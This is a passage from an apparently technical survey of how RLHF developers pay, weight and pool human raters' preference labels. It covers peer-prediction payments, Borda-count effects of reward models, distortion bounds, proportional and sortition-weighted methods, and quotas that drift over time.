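It is also doubtful that a rating platform could charge its workers, who come to earn money and would probably see the charge as a fine. A developer could cap reports at $5 and add a fixed $5 to everyone's fee, so that nobody loses money. In the example, the added fees would cost the developer $15 and the charges would return $2. No platform appears to have tried this, and charges seem better suited to customers who commission a model together.

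### Why paying for agreement invites copying

The obvious way to motivate a rater who cares only about the fee is to pay her a bonus when she agrees with someone who judged the same pair. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that this makes honesty worthwhile only if each rater believes her own choice is also the one a peer is most likely to make. If the bonus is $1 and she expects 70% of raters to share her view, she earns 70 cents on average by being honest and 30 by lying. But if she prefers the short answer and expects 60% of others to choose the long one, she earns 40 cents on average by being honest and 60 by choosing the long one.

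Paying raters simply for agreeing can also reward people who don't read the answers. If everyone clicks the answer on the left, everyone collects the full bonus.

One solution is to pay two raters based on how often they match on the same task, minus how often their answers match on unrelated tasks. Raters who always click left match just as often on unrelated tasks, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this idea to tasks with more than two possible answers, and proves that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that answering without effort pays strictly less. But the method assumes that all tasks are alike before raters answer them. Comparisons don't fit this assumption, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

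### A bonus and a penalty

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this connection between comparisons into a payment. Suppose a rater compares A with B. The developer finds a third answer, C, which one peer has compared with B and another has compared with A. Each report is +1 if the rater prefers the first answer in the pair and −1 otherwise:

payment = (her report on A against B) × (peer's report on C against B) − (her report on A against B) × (peer's report on C against A)

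If she prefers A, she has reason to think that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. If C beats B and loses to A, clicking A earns her 1 × 1 − 1 × (−1) = 2 points, and clicking B earns −2.

If A is better than B, C is equally likely to rank first, second or third before anyone has seen it. C beats B in two of these cases and A in one. If nobody makes mistakes, an honest click therefore earns 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 points on average, and a dishonest one loses the same amount. If everyone identifies the better answer only 80% of the time, an honest click earns 0.24 points on average.

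The theorem shows that honesty pays strictly more than any alternative if the other raters are honest. It also shows that when all raters follow the same strategy, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, although reversing every answer pays the same. The theorem assumes that all raters draw their opinions from one distribution and that the answers look equally promising in advance. It also assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, an even larger majority prefers X to Z. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition.

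A developer needs at least three answers to each prompt, and adding the necessary comparisons can make a dataset up to six times larger. The developer should add 2 points to each payment so that none is negative. *Carrot and Stick* recommends adding 1, but the payments would then be −1, 1 or 3.

The paper tested the method on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With their real preferences, over 75% would have received a positive average payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. To reduce disagreement, the researchers had chosen women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan and took over five minutes to rank the sushi, so the result probably overstates how well the method works in general.

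### Effort and shortcuts

The next table compares the average payment when all raters behave the same way, see the same layout and have no prior information about which answer is better.

| What all raters do | $1 for matching a peer | Bonus-penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Read both answers and judge with 80% accuracy | $0.68 | 0.24 |
| Click at random | $0.50 | 0 |
| Always click the left answer | $1.00 | 0 |
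| Always click the longer answer | $1.00 | 0.67 |

The last row shows a weakness in the bonus-penalty payment. Length ranks the answers consistently and is easy to see, so raters who go by length agree more reliably than raters who use their own judgment. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that each rater's only information is her own judgment.

Even without such shortcuts, the payment has to cover the cost of effort. At $15 an hour, two minutes of reading takes 50 cents' worth of a rater's time. Careful reading earns 0.24 points more than random clicking, so a point must be worth about $2.10 to cover that time. She could then gain or lose over $4 on a single comparison. Over 100 independent comparisons, a careful rater would still have a negative total about 3% of the time.

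*Carrot and Stick* leaves effort out of its main model. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan include it by letting raters choose how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They want a payment rule that discourages uninformed answers and makes honesty and effort worthwhile. But they only "hope to prove" that their proposed rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can do this, so it has no known guarantee yet.

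Developers can also check effort without using other raters' answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gets answers to the same prompt from two models, one known to be better than the other, and judges raters by whether they prefer the better model's answer. A rater who just picks the longer answer will fail this check if the weaker model writes more. A rater who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style will also fail, so the check depends on the developer having the right standard of quality.

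### Paying for agreement between rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks raters to rank several answers and returns to paying for plain agreement. A rater gains a point for each pair of answers she puts in the same order as a peer does, and loses a point for each pair she orders differently. The number of pairs ordered differently is the Kendall tau distance between the two rankings. Four answers form six pairs, so a rater who differs from her peer on one pair earns 5 − 1 = 4 points.

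Plain agreement works here because, in the model, there is one true order and every rater sees a noisy version of it. No answer is more likely than another in advance, so a rater who puts A above B should expect a peer to agree more often than not, even if she thinks the two are close. Raters may also differ in accuracy, which the bonus-penalty theorem doesn't allow.

Honesty gives a rater not only the highest average score but also the best chance of reaching any given score. This matters if she keeps her job only above a certain score. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), no earlier payment based on peers' answers had this second property without strong assumptions. A developer can add it to such a payment by using the score to set the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. For example, bonus-penalty scores of −2, 0 and 2 could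 give a 0%, 50% and 100% chance. Honesty then gives the best chance of winning, but luck plays a larger part and pay follows the quality of the work less closely. On simulated rankings and the sushi data, the Kendall tau payment followed quality more closely than the other rules tested.

Raters could still earn the maximum by all submitting the same ranking. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* recommends shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that they have no shared labels to coordinate on. But raters could coordinate on length instead, since shuffling doesn't hide it, and rephrasing changes the text they are supposed to judge.

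### Weighting raters by past accuracy

Developers can also reward good raters with more influence, but some rules for doing this encourage lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) shows this for raters who want as much weight as possible. In its setting, raters report the probability that an answer is correct, and the platform later learns the truth, for instance from traffic sensors. Suppose a report within 0.2 of the truth (0 or 1) earns a weight of 1, an error of up to 0.5 earns 0.5, and anything worse earns nothing. A rater who is 60% sure can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6, but 0.6 if she reports 0.8.

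They also prove that expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to estimate raters' reliability when nobody knows the correct answers, rewards lying. EM first uses everyone's reports to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. It then gives higher reliability scores to raters who agreed with those estimates, and repeats both steps.

The proof uses the case of a rater whose peers all give the same answer. Suppose five raters each have an estimated reliability of 70%, and four of them report A. The fifth thinks A has only a 30% chance of being correct.

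- If she reports B, EM puts the chance that A is correct at 92.7%, so she gets 7.3% of the credit for a correct answer.
- If she reports A, that chance rises to 98.6%, and she gets 98.6% of the credit.

If her starting reliability counts as seven correct answers out of ten, reporting B lowers it to 64.3% and reporting A raises it to 72.6%. Hao and Duan use an unusual definition of honesty, choosing A at random 30% of the time, which would still give her an average reliability of only 66.8%. EM cannot detect when she is right and the others are wrong.

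Their alternative compares reports with the truth. After each round, it multiplies a rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared difference between her reports and the truth)

where α sets how quickly weights change. If she is 60% sure, her expected squared error is 0.24 when she reports 0.6, 0.28 when she reports 0.8 and 0.40 when she reports 1, so honesty is best. A popular rule called Hedge multiplies the weight by e^(−η × squared error) instead, where η plays the same role as α. This gives a reason to exaggerate, but with η = 0.1 her best report is only 0.605, so the problem is minor when weights change slowly.

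In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to detect whether radio channels were busy. Their rule did better than five alternatives, but the data came from radio receivers rather than people judging answers.

Giving one rater 90% of the weight is reasonable for traffic reports, where one person may be better informed. On a question of values, it would be close to dictatorship, and the platform would have no later outcome to check the rater's accuracy against. A rater with an agenda could also gain weight by answering checkable questions accurately, then use that weight to sway results on questions the platform can't check.

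### When raters truly disagree

EM and the peer-based payments all treat other raters' answers as evidence about whether a rater is right. This can fail when people want different things. A footnote in *Carrot and Stick* gives the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology and others something cheap and easy to use. Someone who wants new technology may do better by lying if her payment depends on the answers of two people from the other group.

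Suppose 80% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, A, C, B, and the other 20% rank them B, C, A. Under the bonus-penalty payment, a minority rater who honestly clicks B over A loses 1.2 points on average. If she clicks A, she earns 1.2, as much as an honest member of the majority. If all minority raters do this, support for A over B rises from 80% to 100%, and the developer sees a false consensus.

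Minority raters have less reason to lie when they are new, because they don't yet know that they are in the minority. Suppose a rater knows that 80% of people share one ranking, but not which one. Since she prefers B, there is an 80% chance that most others do too, and she should expect a random peer to agree with her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Once she learns from her payments that most people prefer A, she should expect agreement only 20% of the time. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that raters who learn from their payments can settle on honesty when their honest answers tend to agree. Here, minority raters would instead learn to lie. Paying raters in occasional lump sums would slow this learning.

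Comparing people with like-minded peers may help. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a method that groups similar raters so that it needs fewer answers to estimate how raters' answers are related. *Carrot and Stick* includes a version for social networks, which rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. In data from the music site Last.fm, 32% of users listened to Lady Gaga. More than 76% of all users would have received a positive payment for honestly saying whether they did, and the average payment was 0.37 points, compared with almost nothing for random answers. But a rating platform rarely knows who its raters' friends are. If it groups raters by their answers instead, those who always choose the longer response will form their own group and agree perfectly.

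On the extension account, penalising dissent is deliberate. Coyne notes that OpenAI also screened InstructGPT's raters by scoring the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. Where raters are supposed to report their own wishes, a flat fee with repeated questions is safer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using repeated questions to compare each rater's answers with her own earlier ones, so someone who consistently disagrees with everyone else isn't penalised. But this won't catch a rater who always clicks the longer answer, because she is consistent too.

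## Combining raters who want different things

Even honest, careful raters disagree, so the method of pooling their labels determines whose wishes the model follows. Suppose 60% of raters have a gap of 1 in favour of answer A and 40% have a gap of 3 in favour of answer B. The average gap is 0.6 in favour of B (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1), but a majority prefers A.

With Bradley-Terry noise, the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second 4.7%, so 45.8% of all labels favour A. A reward model fitted to these labels correctly scores B higher, but only by 0.17, less than a third of the true average difference. If raters never make random errors, 60% of labels favour A, and the model scores A higher by 0.41.

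Noise helps here because it makes click rates depend on how strong a rater's preference is. A gap of 1 moves a rater's click rate 23 percentage points from 50%, and a gap of 3 moves it 45 points. Each B supporter therefore counts about twice as much as an A supporter, although she cares three times as much. Without noise, they would count equally. When raters are more consistent, the result moves towards the majority's preference. With gaps of 1.6 and 4.8, which are in the same ratio, 50.2% of labels favour A.

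Some developers collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority's choice, which distorts the result further. With five noisy raters per comparison, the majority picks A 42% of the time and the fitted gap in favour of B grows from 0.17 to 0.32. With 101 raters, the gap would be about 1.4. The gap depends on how many raters share a comparison and no longer measures anyone's preferences, a problem developers can avoid by keeping every label.

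### Pooled reward models and the Borda count

The general pattern has been known since *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as the rater's identity. The paper proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can score each answer freely.

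Fitting stops when the model predicts as many wins for each answer as the answer actually has, so an answer with more wins must get a higher score. With only two answers, the one with more labels wins. A third answer can change the result, as this example shows:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

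Suppose raters make no errors, and 60% of them rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest even though most raters prefer A. The minority sees a large gap between B and A, and because they place C inside that gap, the labels partly reflect its size.

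This result depends on which answers the developer compares. If the developer draws the two answers in each comparison independently, B gets the top score only when C makes up more than 20% of the answers drawn. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive to misreport from existing results about voting.

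Their example of the harm is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagree. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Penalising answers with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to favour replies that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method detects disagreement, but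 the developer still has to decide how to resolve it.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

Two pools of raters can produce the same share of labels for each output even when their average gaps favour different outputs. In the 60/40 pool, 45.8% of labels favour A, but the average gap favours B. In a second pool, 26% of raters have a gap of 5 in favour of A and 74% have a gap of 1 in favour of B. Again, 45.8% of labels favour A, but here the average gap favours A by 0.56. A developer with one anonymous label per rater can't tell these pools apart, so any rule will choose badly for one of them.

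Gölz and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove a lower bound on distortion. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the gap between two answers' utilities by a number s before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger s means more consistent raters. With s = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99.3% of the time. The lower bound is then 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable welfare.

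If a rater's chance of choosing one output over another rose linearly with the gap between how much they value the two, pooled labels would give the average gap across raters exactly. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so pooled labels give large gaps too little weight.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two models. Each model proposes an answer, and its score is the share of raters who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other's. The goal is a model that no rival can beat on average. The table gives the worst-case distortion with unlimited data. "Limited drift" means the trained model has to stay close to the original.

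| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF | At least about s, at most of order s² | At least exponential in s, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

Collecting more comparisons from each rater doesn't lower the bound for either RLHF or Nash learning. The bound of s/2 applies to any rule that reliably avoids choosing an answer that loses to every alternative, as both methods do. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes, in effect rank AI models by Borda count too.

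These figures are worst cases, and Nash learning can do worse than RLHF on a particular pool. In the three-answer example without noise, A beats each alternative, so Nash learning returns A, which has an average value of 0.6. If the developer samples the three answers equally often, RLHF returns B, which has an average value of 1.2.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, questions how much the exponential result shows about RLHF itself. It attributes the problem to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original model tends to write. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The reply finds that when the two sets of answers have the same distribution, a version of RLHF that clips the reward model's scores has distortion of order s, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

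In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime, a mismatch makes distortion grow roughly as s times a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. A tenfold difference in frequency gives a logarithm of 2.3, and a thousandfold difference gives only 6.9. A summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers concludes that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore avoid the worst results by having raters compare answers that the original model wrote. This doesn't help with the two pools that produce identical labels, because the lower bound still applies.

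### What a "much better" mark adds

Even coarse marks of preference strength can distinguish such pools. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah let each voter rank m options and mark any place where the value drops sharply. Suppose a mark means that the next option is worth at most half as much as the one before it. A vegetarian choosing a restaurant might rank b, d, c, a and put a mark after d, because c and a have little she can eat.

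They measure how much a rule's guarantee worsens when it ignores these marks. For rules that may choose at random, the loss can reach a factor of order √m. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups of voters, each of which ranks a different option first. The first group values its top option at 1 and everything else at 0, while every other voter values all 100 options at 0.01. Without marks, the groups look alike, and a rule that chooses evenly among the ten top options achieves an average value of 0.019. If only the first group marks its preferences as strong, the developer can pick that group's top option, which has an average value of 0.109.

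But voluntary marks don't improve the worst case over all pools, because there may be a pool in which nobody marks anything. If marking is compulsory, randomised rules still have a worst-case distortion of order √m, whatever threshold the developer chooses for a mark. It is an open question whether compulsory marks help deterministic rules.

The choice of questions seems to matter more than their number. The marks compare only neighbours in the ranking, which amounts to 99 questions for 100 options. Kahng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the developer chooses questions freely and keeps distortion below a constant with a number of questions that grows only as (log m)², where m is the number of options.

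These results assume that voters mark honestly and that each voter's values add up to 1. Someone who cares a lot about everything therefore looks the same as someone who cares a little about everything. Equal voting budgets have the same effect.

### Estimating the average preference

When raters state numbers, minimizing squared error gives their average, as with Whitfill and Slocum's prices. Two newer methods try to recover the average from raters' choices alone.

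*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the usual comparisons and changes only the penalty. The standard penalty makes a reward model match the share of raters who prefer each answer. The sign estimator uses a classification penalty, which depends only on whether the model gives the preferred answer the higher score.

This helps, for example, when all raters give accuracy a weight of 1, while half give warmth a weight of 3 and the other half give it −1. Both features then have an average weight of 1.

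- If two answers differ by 1 in accuracy alone, 73% of labels favour the more accurate one, and the fitted gap is 1.
- If they differ by 1 in warmth alone, 61% favour the warmer one, and the fitted gap is only 0.45.

Disagreement about warmth makes it seem less important than it is. If one answer is warmer than another by 1 but less accurate by 0.7, raters prefer it by 0.3 on average, but a reward model with the fitted weights scores it 0.25 lower. The warmer answer still gets 53% of the labels, so a method based only on which answer gets more labels gives the correct result.

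The sign estimator works because raters' weights for warmth are spread symmetrically around the average. In the pool where 26% strongly prefer A, most labels favour B but the average favours A, so the estimator would choose the wrong answer. Aouad and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but these must exclude pools like this one, since no method can distinguish it from the 60/40 pool using one anonymous comparison.

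In simulations with AI-generated personas, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights by nearly 35% compared with standard RLHF. It also reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. A later summary of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real feedback data. A developer could easily try the method, because it fits into existing training software and doesn't require records of who gave each label.

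Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, recover raters' average weights by choosing the comparisons carefully. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that raters value answers by weighted features, but they also give every rater's weight vector a length of 1. If a rater's comparisons cover all directions evenly, the feature differences between the answers she chooses and those she rejects average out to a fixed multiple of her weights. The multiple is the same for everyone, so the developer can recover the average weights by pooling one comparison from each of many raters. The average weights are enough to find an answer with nearly the highest average welfare.

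The average isn't enough for goals that depend on how much people differ, such as average welfare minus a penalty for its standard deviation. Suppose one answer is worth 0.5 to everybody, and another is worth 1 to 80% of people and −1 to the other 20%. The second has the higher average, at 0.6, but its standard deviation is 0.8. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, it scores 0.2, below the first answer's 0.5.

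One comparison per rater can't reveal the spread. For example, if half of one pool wants more warmth and half wants less, and a second pool divides the same way over brevity, every comparison splits 50–50 in both pools. Asking each rater two questions tells the pools apart. In the first question, the warmer answer is slightly briefer than the cooler one, and in the second it is slightly longer. Raters who care about warmth choose the warmer answer both times or neither time, while raters who care about brevity choose it exactly once.

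Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, and that one is enough if it also records whether the preference is strong. A developer therefore gains a lot by recording which labels came from the same person, information that many datasets lack. They assume that the developer can produce a pair of answers differing in any chosen combination of features, which would be difficult with real text.

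Giving all raters weights of equal length is also a substantive choice, because it removes differences in how much raters care overall before the method maximises welfare. If A and B differ in a single feature, the gaps of 1 and 3 in the 60/40 pool both become 1, and the average then favours A by 0.2.

### Answering in proportion to support

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want proportional behaviour instead of the highest average, so that the model gives each answer roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like it best. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, both RLHF and Nash learning return A every time when nothing limits the model's drift from its starting point.

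Pairwise labels limit how many raters can have a given answer as their favourite, even though they don't reveal each rater's favourite. If only 40% of raters prefer B to A, at most 40% can like B best. The method finds this upper limit for each answer by taking the lowest share of raters who prefer it to any one alternative, then divides the limits by their total to get probabilities. In the three-answer example without noise, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, so the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. The average value is 0.84, less than the 1.2 from always giving B.

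The limits can be too loose. Suppose half of the raters rank the answers A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Each answer has a limit of 50%, so the model gives each answer a third of the time, even though C is nobody's favourite. Pairwise data can't distinguish this pool from one where a third of raters like C best, because both can produce the same labels.

If A's supporters in this pool pretend to like C least, C's limit falls to 0% and A's probability rises from 33% to 50%. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the raters can never raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2. This bound is weak for small groups, since 10% of raters could in principle raise their favourite to 55%. A tighter bound keeps the favourite at or below 50% when its limit and the group's share are both at most 50%, but raters can still gain by lying under either bound.

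Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. No method can both give every group some share and always return an answer that beats each alternative. Kim and colleagues proposed a setting that moves gradually from one to the other and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided how often the method chose it by the share of people who liked it best, and they used the lowest of these ratios to measure proportionality. They also measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the chosen film to a random one.

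| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method, most proportional setting | 59.9% | 0.49 |

When one group lied strategically, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under an intermediate setting of the proportional method.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on labels from GPT-4.1 that represented groups with different tastes in style. Proportionality rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50, and the win rate fell by less than a percentage point. For groups with different levels of expertise, proportionality rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Neither test used disagreements between real people.

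Proportional answers make most sense for tastes and contested values. They make less sense for facts, because if 10% of raters are wrong about a medication dose, the model will give a wrong dose 10% of the time. They also don't personalise the model, since its answers don't depend on who is asking. If 60% of raters prefer A, a user who prefers B still gets A 60% of the time.

### Who is sampled and how much they count

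A developer who wants feedback to be "representative" has three choices to make: whom to sample, how much each person counts and how to compare strength between people. Changing any one of them can reverse the result in the 60/40 pool:

| Choice | Change | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pool as described | 0.6 for B |
| Who is sampled | 80% of the recruited raters prefer A, matching the model's users | 0.2 for A |
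| How much each person counts | Each A supporter labels three times as many comparisons as each B supporter | 0.27 for A |
| How strength is compared | The developer scales everyone's gaps to the same size | 0.2 for A |

Developers often make the second choice by accident, because ordinary training weights every label equally, which gives more influence to people who label more.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, address the first two choices with a method called DemPO. It borrows from citizens' assemblies, which use a lottery to pick a panel that matches the population. Suppose a pool contains 80 younger and 20 older raters, the population is half and half, and the panel has ten seats. Each younger rater then has a 5 in 80 chance of selection and each older rater has a 5 in 20 chance. The method has two versions:

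- **Hard Panel** draws one panel and trains only on its members' labels.
- **Soft Panel** keeps everyone and weights each rater by her chance of selection. In the example, an older rater counts four times as much as a younger one.

Both versions divide a rater's weight by the number of comparisons she labelled, so labelling more doesn't give her more influence. The Soft Panel's training objective is exactly the average of the Hard Panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Unequal weights make the data less informative. By the standard formula for weighted surveys, the 100 raters in the example provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

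Sana and colleagues applied DemPO to PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot replies. They set quotas for US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion, and trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

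| Training data (8-billion-parameter models) | Raters | Comparisons | Preferred to the model trained on everyone equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |

Sana and colleagues credit representativeness for these gains, but it probably doesn't explain most of the Hard Panel's advantage. The Soft Panel targets the same population and uses ten times as much data, yet it gained only two points. The Hard Panel's model also saw each comparison about 20 times, while the others saw each about twice, because all the models trained for the same number of steps. A model trained on PRISM's own US sample of 230 raters, another small dataset, came second overall. Shortening the training for the two small datasets left the order unchanged. The five models in the main comparison don't include one trained on 145 randomly chosen raters, which would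 help separate the effects of panel size and representativeness.

The Soft Panel's small gain also has two possible causes, since the panel both matches the population and stops prolific raters from counting more. The panel was meant to be American, but only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States, because the lottery drew on every country in PRISM to find enough people who fitted the quotas.

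Quotas change the result only where the chosen attributes predict what people want. If young and old raters split between A and B in the same proportions, reweighting by age changes nothing. The quotas also apply to each attribute separately, so a panel can have the right number of older people and the right number of graduates but no older graduates. Most preference datasets also don't record demographic information, and collecting it raises privacy concerns.

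### Choosing whom to ask next

A developer who can't afford human labels for everything might let an AI system predict most of them. But the system will predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', so the developer has to decide whose answers to check. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), which uses a fixed number of human labels where they improve the data most.

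WAPA first estimates how wrong each predicted label is using other AI models. Suppose the predictor gives a person a 90% chance of preferring A, while the other models' average is 30%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. For a second comparison, where the predictor and the other models all give 50%, it is 0.25. WAPA therefore prioritizes the first comparison, where the predictor is confident but probably wrong, whereas a method that prioritizes uncertain predictions would choose the second.

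It then multiplies the expected improvement by the person's priority. A person's accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error of her labels. In one of the main settings, priority is proportional to

(weight chosen by the developer) / (accuracy score + 0.5)⁶

With equal weights, someone with a score of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the priority of someone with 0.9. WAPA picks the comparison with the largest gain, updates that person's score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible selection based on the estimates, though the estimates may be wrong.

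With human labels for 20% of comparisons, WAPA achieved 75 to 86% of the average improvement a model gained from true labels for all comparisons. The best competing method achieved 50 to 59%, but the two methods differed in predictive accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

Choosing whom to prioritise affected the accuracy of the labels much more than the accuracy of the trained model. When poorly predicted people got no extra priority, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the population raised the accuracy of that group's labels by 9 to 10 points. But across four combinations of settings that Ding and colleagues tried, each measure of the trained model's accuracy on the people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Finding labels likely to be wrong seems to have mattered more than choosing whose labels to prioritise.

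The training experiments used personas with synthetic preferences rather than real people. In a small further test, 13 human raters ranked answers by how well they suited a given persona. WAPA had about the same average rank as a model trained entirely on true labels, but that model came first more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27% for WAPA.

WAPA's "welfare" measures how accurately the data record each person's preferences, not how much they like the finished model. The model in these experiments receives a description of the person it is answering, so it can give different people different answers. A developer who needs one answer for everybody could use WAPA to collect better labels, but would still have to choose a rule for combining them.

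## Keeping the weights valid when tasks and raters change

A developer sets budgets, quotas and weights for particular tasks and raters, but those tasks and raters change. New users bring new prompts, and raters leave, get tired or change their minds. The old settings still produce normal-looking numbers, so the developer may not notice that a vote or a "strong" label no longer means what it used to.

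### When every batch gets the same budget

The rater with 82 credits cast 8, 4, 1 and 1 votes on comparisons with gaps of 8, 4, 1 and 1. Her next batch has four trivial comparisons, each with a gap of 1. Quadratic pricing still makes her votes proportional to her gaps within the batch, so she splits the credits equally and casts √(82/4), or about 4.5, votes on each. A choice between two birthday poems now gets more weight than the comparison about the landlord's deposit, which got 4 votes although she cares about it four times as much.

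She was honest in both batches, but a vote represents a gap of 1 in the first and only 0.22 in the second. A reward model trained on both gives the votes equal weight. If easy and hard prompts arrive together, the developer can remove most of this error by shuffling them before dividing them into large batches. Shuffling doesn't work when the mix changes over months, because early prompts never share a batch with late ones.

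### A quota that no longer fits

Quotas fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer lets raters mark 50% of their preferences as strong, which was the true share when the project began. The tasks then get harder, and the share rises to 80%. In every 100 comparisons, a rater now has to mark 30 strong preferences as weak. Her "strong" labels are still true, but 30 of her 50 "weak" labels are false.

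*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) distinguishes between error from an outdated quota and error from an unusual batch, because larger batches reduce only the second. With 10,000 comparisons, a correct quota would force about 40 false reports by chance, while the outdated quota forces 3,000.

More levels of strength can make the damage worse. Suppose a rater has 50 strong, 30 medium and 20 weak preferences, but the quota allows 20, 30 and 50. She could meet the quota with 30 lies by marking 30 strong preferences as weak. But if a report's influence rises evenly from weak to strong, she does better to mark those 30 as medium, which forces her to mark all 30 medium preferences as weak, for a total of 60 lies. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies" and prove a tight bound on its size. In their example, a doctor with many patients chooses among three medications under a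 quota that underestimates the need for one of them by 1 percentage point. Fewer than 2% of patients then get the wrong medication.

They also prove that no other scheme without payments can improve on the quota's guarantee, so the developer needs a better estimate of how often preferences are strong. The quota labels don't provide one, because raters who fill a 50% quota always mark half their preferences as strong. The developer could get a better estimate by having raters label a small sample of comparisons without a quota, after truthfully telling them that those labels won't be used to train anything. Existing quota schemes for preferences that change over time don't avoid the problem, because, as Ball and Kattwinkel note, these schemes rely on precise knowledge of how the preferences change.

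*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) describes payments that keep people honest even if the designer's initial estimate of how their information is distributed is slightly wrong. The designer starts with a wide safety margin and uses the honest reports to refine the estimate. No payment rule of this kind works for every possible distribution, so a designer whose first estimate is badly wrong has no guarantee of honest reports.

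### Carrying credits between batches

If unspent credits carry over, raters can save them during easy batches. Suppose the rater has 164 credits for two batches and knows that the four trivial comparisons will come first and the harder batch second. Her best plan is to spend about 8 credits on the first batch and 156 on the second. She casts 1.4 votes on each comparison with a gap of 1, 5.5 on the deposit and 11 on the dose. Her votes are now proportional to her gaps across both batches, and she has saved more than 90% of her first 82 credits. A developer should therefore want to see heavy saving after an easy batch.

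But raters rarely know how hard the next batch will be. If the second batch is equally likely to be easy or hard, the rater now spends 19 credits on the first batch, or 2.2 votes per comparison.

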